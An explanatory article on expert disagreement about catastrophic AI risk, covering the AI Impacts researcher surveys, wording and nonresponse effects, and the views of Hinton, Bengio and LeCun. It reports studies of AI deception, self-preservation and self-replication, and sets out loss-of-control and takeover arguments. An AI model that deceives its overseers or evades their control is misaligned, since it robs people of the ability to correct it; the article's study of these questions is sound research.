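# Expert disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI, and whether scientific assessments can reach consensus

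## What scientific consensus means, and why a future catastrophe tests it

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. People in the field informally call the probability of such a catastrophe p(doom). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

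Scientists have reached agreement about large dangers they once argued over, including ozone depletion and global warming. In those cases they had something to measure, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. Nobody can measure an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so it is unclear whether the same methods can produce agreement about AI.

Governments care about the answer because they commission scientific assessments, reports in which appointed experts review the published evidence on a question without prescribing policy. Officials ask for one when a decision depends on research they cannot judge for themselves. Two international assessments now cover AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition of a series that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England. The United Nations General Assembly set up the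 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members released a preliminary report in July 2026.

### Three things called consensus

People expect a scientific assessment to deliver a consensus, but they use that word for three different things.

- **Shared opinion:** most qualified experts, asked separately, give the same answer. A survey can establish this.
- **Convergence of evidence:** independent lines of inquiry, any of which could have come out differently, point to the same conclusion.
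- **A common text:** a group of authors accepts one set of words. Where the authors are writing a scientific assessment, the statement they are jointly willing to put their names to is an assessment consensus.

Holden Thorp, editor of the journal *Science*, thinks that confusing the meanings of "consensus" does damage. In an editorial quoted in Science Surf's *How to consensus*, he wrote that scientists use the word to mean convergence of evidence, not an opinion poll of their colleagues or a deal negotiated at a conclave. He would prefer that they say "convergence of evidence" instead. John Hawks, discussing the editorial in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, relays one practical reason: if the public hears "consensus" as a poll result, opponents can discredit it by producing a few scientists who disagree. *Appeals to the climate consensus can give the wrong impression*, published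 in The Conversation, complains that the public may also take the consensus on climate change to be a negotiated deal, when the case for human causes rests on physical patterns such as a stratosphere that cools while the air below it warms.

Agreement among several methods is strong evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of misleading researchers toward the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the errors all come from a shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance is still 20%, and the second and third methods add no evidence.

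Shared opinion, converging evidence and a joint statement can each exist without the other two. Suppose a town wants to know whether its old dam will fail. In one case, eighteen of the region's twenty engineers believe it will hold, because all eighteen read the same inspection report twenty years ago. They share an opinion, but it rests on a single line of evidence and they have made no joint statement. In a second case, seepage readings, a survey of the wall's tilt and concrete samples all indicate that the dam is weakening, but three separate teams did the work and hardly anyone has read all three papers. The evidence has converged, but most engineers still think the dam is sound. In a third case, the town council appoints six engineers, who have only patchy data. Three expect a failure and three don't, but all six sign the sentence "Existing data cannot rule out a failure within thirty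 years." They have a joint statement, but no shared opinion about the dam and no converging evidence.

Signing a report can also imply more or less agreement with it. Members of the UN panel affirm that they broadly agree with its report, but the panel does not expect them to endorse every point. Critics distrust statements that groups reach by deliberation, and the book *Expert Consensus in Science* (2025) argues for improving the procedures rather than giving them up.

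### Measured and prospective risk

AI presents both measured and prospective risks. A measured risk is a harm already under way, whose size and cause people can observe. A prospective risk is a harm that has not occurred, so people must infer it from theory, models and partial evidence. The UN panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of public figures across 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and anyone who doubts the count can examine the cases. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence for risks that may arise from future AI capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

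A single subject often includes both measured and prospective risks. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so that risk is measured, though badly. An AI-run attack that cuts off a country's electricity for months would be a prospective risk.

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. AI has not yet caused harm on this scale. Someone might deliberately use AI to kill on that scale, for instance by designing a pathogen. The other route is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Experts disagree most sharply about this second route.

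Experts define loss of control differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the risk is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the International AI Safety Report, a system must be operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An AI agent that evades its operators for a weekend before they shut it down would plausibly count under the European definition but would not under the report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries.

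Loss of control comes in degrees, and only the extreme end is a catastrophe. An expert can therefore consistently hold that small losses of control are certain and that a catastrophic one is very unlikely.

Governments can often wait for better data on a measured risk, but with a prospective one they face what both international assessments call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they rely on thin evidence and may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may act too late. For human extinction, neither option is comfortable, because the only observation that would settle the matter is the extinction itself.

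### What a probability means when the event can happen only once

Some probabilities are frequencies. If a factory's records show that two in a hundred of its fuses fail, the next fuse has about a 2% chance of failing, and anyone with the records will get the same number. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe, because we have no group of similar civilizations in which to count catastrophes.

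A person who says "10%" about a one-off event is therefore stating a degree of belief: how strongly they expect it, given what they know. An urn gives the number some content. Put ten balls in it, one of them red. Somebody whose degree of belief is 10% would be indifferent between winning a prize if they draw the red ball and winning the same prize if the event occurs. (For extinction the bet is imaginary, since nobody would be around to collect.)

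Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with each other, so a person cannot give a 10% chance to extinction by 2050 and a 5% chance to extinction by 2100. Others can also check a forecaster's record, because about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster calls 10% likely should happen. This tests the forecaster but does not show whether any single forecast was right.

Waiting to see what happens does not help much either. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the result favors the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, the result favors the first by ten to one, but that evidence comes too late to be useful.

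When two experts disagree about AI risk, they are often answering different questions. One may have in mind extinction this century, and the other a severe accident in the next ten years. If they do mean the same event, their answers can differ because they started with different assumptions or because they read the same evidence differently.

Experts can also disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the earlier odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two experts both give a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that advanced AI systems will tend to deceive their overseers. A laboratory then reports that a model deceived its testers. One expert thinks this result is five times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so her odds become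 5 to 19, or about 21%. Her colleague suspects that the wording of the test prompted the deception and would have done so whether or not the hypothesis is true, so he multiplies his odds by only 1.2 and ends at about 6%. Both have calculated correctly from the same study. Their crux, meaning the question whose answer would change their estimates, is how much an artificial test reveals about ordinary behavior.

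Differences between experts' estimates also compound. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario: AI systems must have the necessary capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. An expert who gives these conditions probabilities of 90%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, gets an overall probability of 27%. An expert who gives them 50%, 10% and 20% gets 1%.

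### The argument that assessments cannot settle the question

These distinctions make it possible to state a common suspicion about AI assessments as an argument:

1. Scientific assessments work by consensus.
2. Consensus needs evidence that the experts share.
3. The evidence on AI catastrophe is indirect.
4. So scientific assessments cannot settle how large the risk of AI catastrophe is.

Premise 3 is the hardest to dispute. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it and applied to real use. They graded the evidence overall as "weakly plausible",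 and stress that this is not a probability. No study scored high on applying to real use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so results for newer models may differ, but they argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties.

That shared weakness matters more than the indirectness. Plenty of settled science rests on indirect evidence. Physicists agree about what happens at the center of the Sun, for example, though nobody has been there. To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, the argument needs an unstated premise that indirect evidence cannot converge, which is false as a general claim. It may be true of AI for now, at least within the laboratory work. Nineteen studies that all rely on artificial settings are like three methods that rest on one assumption, and a twentieth of the same kind would not help much.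 The theoretical arguments for loss of control are a separate line of inquiry, and Uuk and colleagues say explicitly that their review does not refute them.

Premise 2 is doubtful in both directions. Experts can share evidence and still disagree, as the two who read the deception study did. Real reviewers may have done the same over situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show it reliably in experiments. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly implausible", mainly because the methodologically strongest study they reviewed found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but could not separate self-knowledge from memorized text. Uuk and colleagues concede that more generous scoring could reverse their rating, and the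 two groups did not review the same set of studies, so this case is only suggestive.

Conversely, people can accept a common text without agreeing about the evidence on the main question. Some researchers who want more consensus in AI are counting on this. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges a leading machine-learning conference to take on the job, they acknowledge "immense disagreement" among experts but reply that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first. They add that opponents can still agree on better measurement or on a procedure for reducing an uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records this kind of agreement. It covers which research to do, and people can support it whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

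Premise 1 may be wrong about what assessments are for. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. An assessment that reported a range of estimates and explained why they differ would serve its purpose even without agreement on a number.

The word "settle" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. When the panel released its report, the United Nations (2026) quoted its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Anyone who puts the risk above zero can accept that statement, whether their estimate is 0.1% or 90%. It settles that the risk has not been ruled out, but a government would need to know much more to decide how much money or delay the risk justifies.

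## What surveys of AI researchers show, and what their spread measures

The best-known evidence about what AI researchers think of catastrophic risk comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads the series, first ran it in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when they expect various advances and how good or bad they think the results will be.

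The 2023 round is the largest with published results. AI Impacts found working e-mail addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six top venues in 2022, and offered nearly all of them $50 to take part (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Of these, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question in October 2023. The earlier rounds surveyed only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

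These answers date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and many respondents may have changed their minds since. The 2024 round could show whether they did, but late in 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". A year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers when comparing language models' answers with those of humans.

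### What the 2023 respondents answered

Each respondent got two questions that mentioned human extinction, one of which went to everybody. For that question, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

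Near the end of the survey, each person estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions of this question and gave each person one at random. In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the loss-of-control version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

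| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, is inconsistent about the last column. The abstract says "at least" a 10% chance, and a later passage says "greater than". "At least" must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control wording is exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10%.

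The medians have hardly moved since the series began. On the overall-impact question the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the general and loss-of-control wordings had already produced 5% and 10% in 2022. The high answers did come down a little, since the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Over the same period, the date by which respondents collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers came to expect such machines much sooner without becoming more afraid of them. (The 2023 round included more conferences, but people from the original two answered much like the rest.)

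### Median, mean and spread

For the generally worded question, the mean answer is more than three times the median. This could happen if, for example, ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. The two highest answers would account for about three quarters of that mean. If the person who answered 80% had answered 20% instead, the mean would fall to 10.2% and the median would still be 5%.

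Ten answers of 5% also have a median of 5%, even though everyone in that group agrees. A measure of spread, or how far apart the answers lie, distinguishes the two groups. The usual one is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an answer and the mean. It is about 24 percentage points for the list that runs from 0 to 80%, and zero for ten answers of 5%. Kauk calculated a standard deviation of 23 points for the 1,321 real answers to the general wording. The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%.

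Journalists often miss this distinction. Semafor reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. In the invented list, six of the ten people gave 5% or more, but only two gave exactly 5%. Similarly, about 58% of respondents in the real survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and many of them put it much higher.

A mean can mislead as badly as a median. If ten people each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, their mean is 10%. The mean is also 10% if one person says 100% and nine say 0%, though nobody in that group believes 10%. Either the nine or the one must be badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out why the one person is certain. The standard deviation is zero for the unanimous group and 30 points for the divided one. The AI researchers' standard deviation is 23 points, which is closer to that of the divided group.

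A set of medians can also be misleading when read as a collective forecast, because it need not match any respondent's views. On the overall-impact question, each person's five probabilities had to add up to 100%. The five means do so (23, 29, 21, 18 and 9%), but the five medians (10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%) add up to only 75%.

A bigger sample would not shrink the spread of answers. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the mean estimates what people like these respondents would say on average to within about a point. Four times as many answers would halve that error, but individual answers would still range from 0% to 70%. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their forecasts of dates, where the confidence interval narrowed in 2023 only because more people took part.

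Disagreement between people is also different from each person's own uncertainty. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Most researchers are unsure, and a typical optimist and a typical pessimist may be closer to each other than either is to the people who answer 0% or 90%.

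Respondents can also agree without knowing the answer. Kauk asked 241 language models the general wording of the question. Their median answer was 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers'. The models learned from much of the same text, which may well include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their agreement therefore probably reflects shared sources rather than independent judgments.

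### How the answer depends on who answers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent in late 2019 to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About 20% responded, and 373 people answered a question on long-run impact almost identical to the AI Impacts one. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys.

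The gap between the 5% and 2% medians is probably less meaningful than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the median can jump from 5% to 2% when a few people in the middle change their answers slightly. Zhang and colleagues also converted each person's full set of answers into a score, where 0 is neutral and 1 is good on balance. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant.

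For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people who work on getting computers to process human language whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, with 327 people taking part out of a target population of 6,323.

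The 64% majority against is less reassuring than it sounds, because "plausible" has no fixed meaning. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could honestly answer either way, so the majority may include many people who would have written 2% or 5% on the AI Impacts form.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers, and many of the predictions were wrong. Respondents greatly overestimated, for example, how many of their colleagues thought that making models larger could solve real-world problems. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 56% of respondents believed they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. One researcher's impression of what the field thinks is therefore weak evidence of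 the field's actual views.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers without asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take part and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, a result the team describes as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

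The 3% and the 5% median are compatible because the teams asked about different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which she can see happening. Similarly, when the AI Impacts respondents rated eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario.

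The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, meaning whether people can get AI systems to act on human values and stay under human direction. A further 1% were about disempowerment, which the AI Impacts wording combines with extinction. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so the combined share is between 4% and 8%. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

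One of the team's comparisons suggests that some people who dismiss the risk of extinction may simply doubt that anyone will build a machine that could cause it. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people at everything) is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who think it inevitable, 5% raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who do not.

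Estimates are much higher among people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, agreed to share their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The lowest answer, 5%, equaled the median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates also include other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

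Selection probably explains most of that gap, since few people build a career around a danger they consider negligible. But the attendees still disagreed widely, with answers from 5% to 95% and a standard deviation of 24 points, about the same as for ordinary AI researchers. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more.

An event's audience can be even more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard University, who answered a question adapted from the general wording. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%. The organizers had added a qualification to the question and offered bands instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress had passed since the AI Impacts survey. Still, the tenfold difference in medians on nearly the same question shows that "people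 who know about AI put the risk at X" means little unless you know which people were asked.

### How much of the spread comes from the wording

People may give different numbers because they have different events in mind, and also because the form of the question raises or lowers their answers. The AI Impacts survey tests part of the second explanation through random assignment.

The time limit made little difference. The median was the same for both wordings, and the mean was 14.4% for the 100-year wording, compared with 16.2% for the general wording. Either most people who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, or respondents paid little attention to the limit.

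Naming a cause had a larger effect. The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher answers than the group asked about extinction through AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. The means differed by three points, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce between groups this large. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

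The answer format also seems to matter. The general wording produced a mean of 16.2%, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes on the overall-impact question was only 9%. If anything, the second figure should have been higher, because that question includes every extremely bad outcome and assumes high-level machine intelligence exists. But it required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, so someone who gave 60% to the two good ones had less left for the extremely bad one.

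The largest inconsistency in the survey is about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they are almost 70 years apart. The gap is a reason not to rely on any single figure, though it doesn't show that the probabilities of extinction are off by a similar factor.

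None of the published rounds separates extinction from disempowerment, which Grace lists in the FAQ as a limitation of the survey. She suspects that many respondents weren't thinking of literal extinction, since some said so in their comments. One attendee at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore answer 3% and 30%, if one counts only human extinction and the other also counts a world in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important.

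#### Percentages or odds

Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found a wording effect far larger than any of these. The paper is best known for a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in past forecasting contests) stayed far apart after months of debate, but the wording effect comes from an experiment on members of the public. College graduates who estimated the chance of extinction as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

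Grace doubts that AI researchers would react in the same way, though if they did, their 5% might mean very little. She argues in the FAQ that somebody whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, which can't all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, although they had presumably come across more examples of unlikely events.

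An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the experiment, wrote in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's experts, because most of them already had considered views. The odds format is not neutral either, because its lightning example suggests that the right answer is very small, much as a blank followed by a percent sign suggests a whole number between 0 and 100.

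These replies are reasonable, but only an experiment on AI researchers could settle the matter. The ten invented answers from earlier show how much the odds effect could matter. If the two people who wrote 1% meant one in a million, the median stays at 5% and the mean falls to 16%. If the two people who wrote 5% also meant one in a million, the median drops to almost nothing, while the mean is still 15%. So the odds effect could in principle bring the headline figure of 5% close to zero, but it could not change the mean or the spread much, because both depend on the people who wrote 20%, 40% and 80%.

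None of the factors AI Impacts varied comes close to explaining the full range of estimates. Among 1,321 people who read the same sentence, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The remaining spread is some mixture of different interpretations of the question, such as whether disempowerment counts, and real disagreement about the future. Separating the two requires asking people for their reasons along with their numbers, as Field did.

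### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If those who worry about AI were more likely to take part, the published risk estimates are too high.

On the overall-impact question, 57.8% of the 2,704 respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is about 1,560 published researchers, or one in twelve of everyone contacted. Whatever the people who did not respond think, this disproves the idea that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which Grace gives as one of her main reasons for running the survey. A claim about the typical researcher, though, requires assuming that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

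Grace's evidence for that assumption is indirect but fairly good. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. People for whom the subject had only come up "in conversation a few times" are very unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about it.

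This rules out the simplest kind of bias, in which worried activists produce the 5%, but not every kind. Some people decline because they dislike such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had declined to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate lowers the overall estimate.

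Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The overall-impact question does require this assumption, but the three wordings of the extinction question do not, and their medians are just as high or higher.

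Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions discussed extinction without specifying a mechanism. The loss-of-control question does outline one, and it drew higher estimates than the question that names none. People who had worked through the possible mechanisms would not find one of them likelier than all of them together, so the result supports Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents are not carrying out "a careful risk analysis". Grace largely concedes this, calling the numbers rough estimates and writing that there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

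Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to AI Impacts leaving conferences devoted to AI ethics out of its sample. She also suspected that junior researchers, who have less e-mail to deal with, were more likely to respond. She was right about who responds, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But AI Impacts found that their opinions were much the same, with 59% of them giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% overall. The share was lower, 48%, among people with 20 years or more in their field.

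Other critics distrust the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, and the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that people in AI increasingly resent the movement's influence. Grace replied that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She adds in the FAQ that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, which she says reduces bias. The funding could still have influenced which questions AI Impacts chose to ask. Researchers worried about extinction will ask about it, just as O'Donovan's team, which doubted that the subject deserved its prominence, asked an open question.

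O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey is badly framed, because asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace calls their methods worse in most relevant ways and cites a 4% response rate, the share of invited people whose answers they analyzed. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Measured the same way, as the share of contacted people who finished, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for O'Donovan's team. AI Impacts' better sample makes its figures a more trustworthy record of how researchers would answer, but it doesn't make the researchers good forecasters.

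AI researchers have a mixed record as forecasters. Zhang and colleagues report that respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a human benchmark on Atari video games by late 2033. An AI system did so in March 2020. But the respondents also expected about four of the listed milestones to be reached by January 2022, and only two were.

### What the respondents agreed on

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, and 34% wanted it prioritized much more. Only 8% wanted it prioritized less. The share who wanted it prioritized more was 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

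The breadth of the question helps explain this. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their abilities. Its examples included making models easier to interpret, policy research, and reducing bias. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0% can support all of these.

Respondents agreed less on a narrower question. They read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system may pursue a badly specified goal to extremes, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

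Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one (including 16% who chose "much faster"). If the people who got each question are typical of the whole sample, at least 8% of respondents wanted both more safety research and faster progress.

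## What the prominent scientists disagree about

Survey respondents seldom explain their estimates of AI risk. The scientists who argue about it in public have also given reasons, which show which assumptions make their estimates differ. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. LeCun also did his postdoctoral research with Hinton in Toronto, so ignorance of the technology can't explain why the three disagree about its risks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) points out that LeCun is now the only one of them who is not deeply concerned.

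### Their estimates, and when they gave them

Hinton's number is the most famous. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave. On September 9, 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of human extinction did not seem unreasonable and that it would be silly to say 1%. He added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, because people have never dealt with a technology that may soon be smarter than they are. (These remarks come from a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).)

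Hinton's percentage has stayed between 10 and 20, but he now thinks the danger may be much closer. He said on the same program that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A 10% risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.26% a year, while the same risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, four times as much. So Hinton may have become considerably more worried without changing his percentage.

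Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that he estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. In 2026, as co-chair of the UN panel, he has stressed what science cannot yet guarantee. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, is better known for his argument about the risk than for an estimate of its probability. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is 99%, far higher than Bengio's. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligent system.

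On the other side, LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he wrote that he could not see how AI would cause extinction, and that AI would help against dangers such as pandemics. In a public debate in Toronto that June, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI is not an existential threat. Ng's and Mitchell's statements predate today's AI agents, so they are more useful as arguments than as current estimates.

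Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. They object that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI "treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

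### The case for catastrophe in four steps

Most of the worried scientists' arguments fit a chain of four claims:

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people (capability).
2. Those systems will pursue goals of their own (goals).
3. People will fail to detect this or to correct it (correction).
4. Institutions will fail to contain the result (containment).

Someone who firmly rejects any one of the four can put the risk from this route near zero while accepting the rest.

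#### Capability

The best reason to expect far more capable systems is that AI can help to build better AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) apply this argument to "transformative AI", meaning machines that could do every economically valuable task better than people. While people do the research, progress depends on how many researchers there are and how fast they work. Once AI does it, more computing power means more researchers, because software, unlike a brain, can be copied. The forecasts they collect for the arrival of such systems range from 2027 to 2047.

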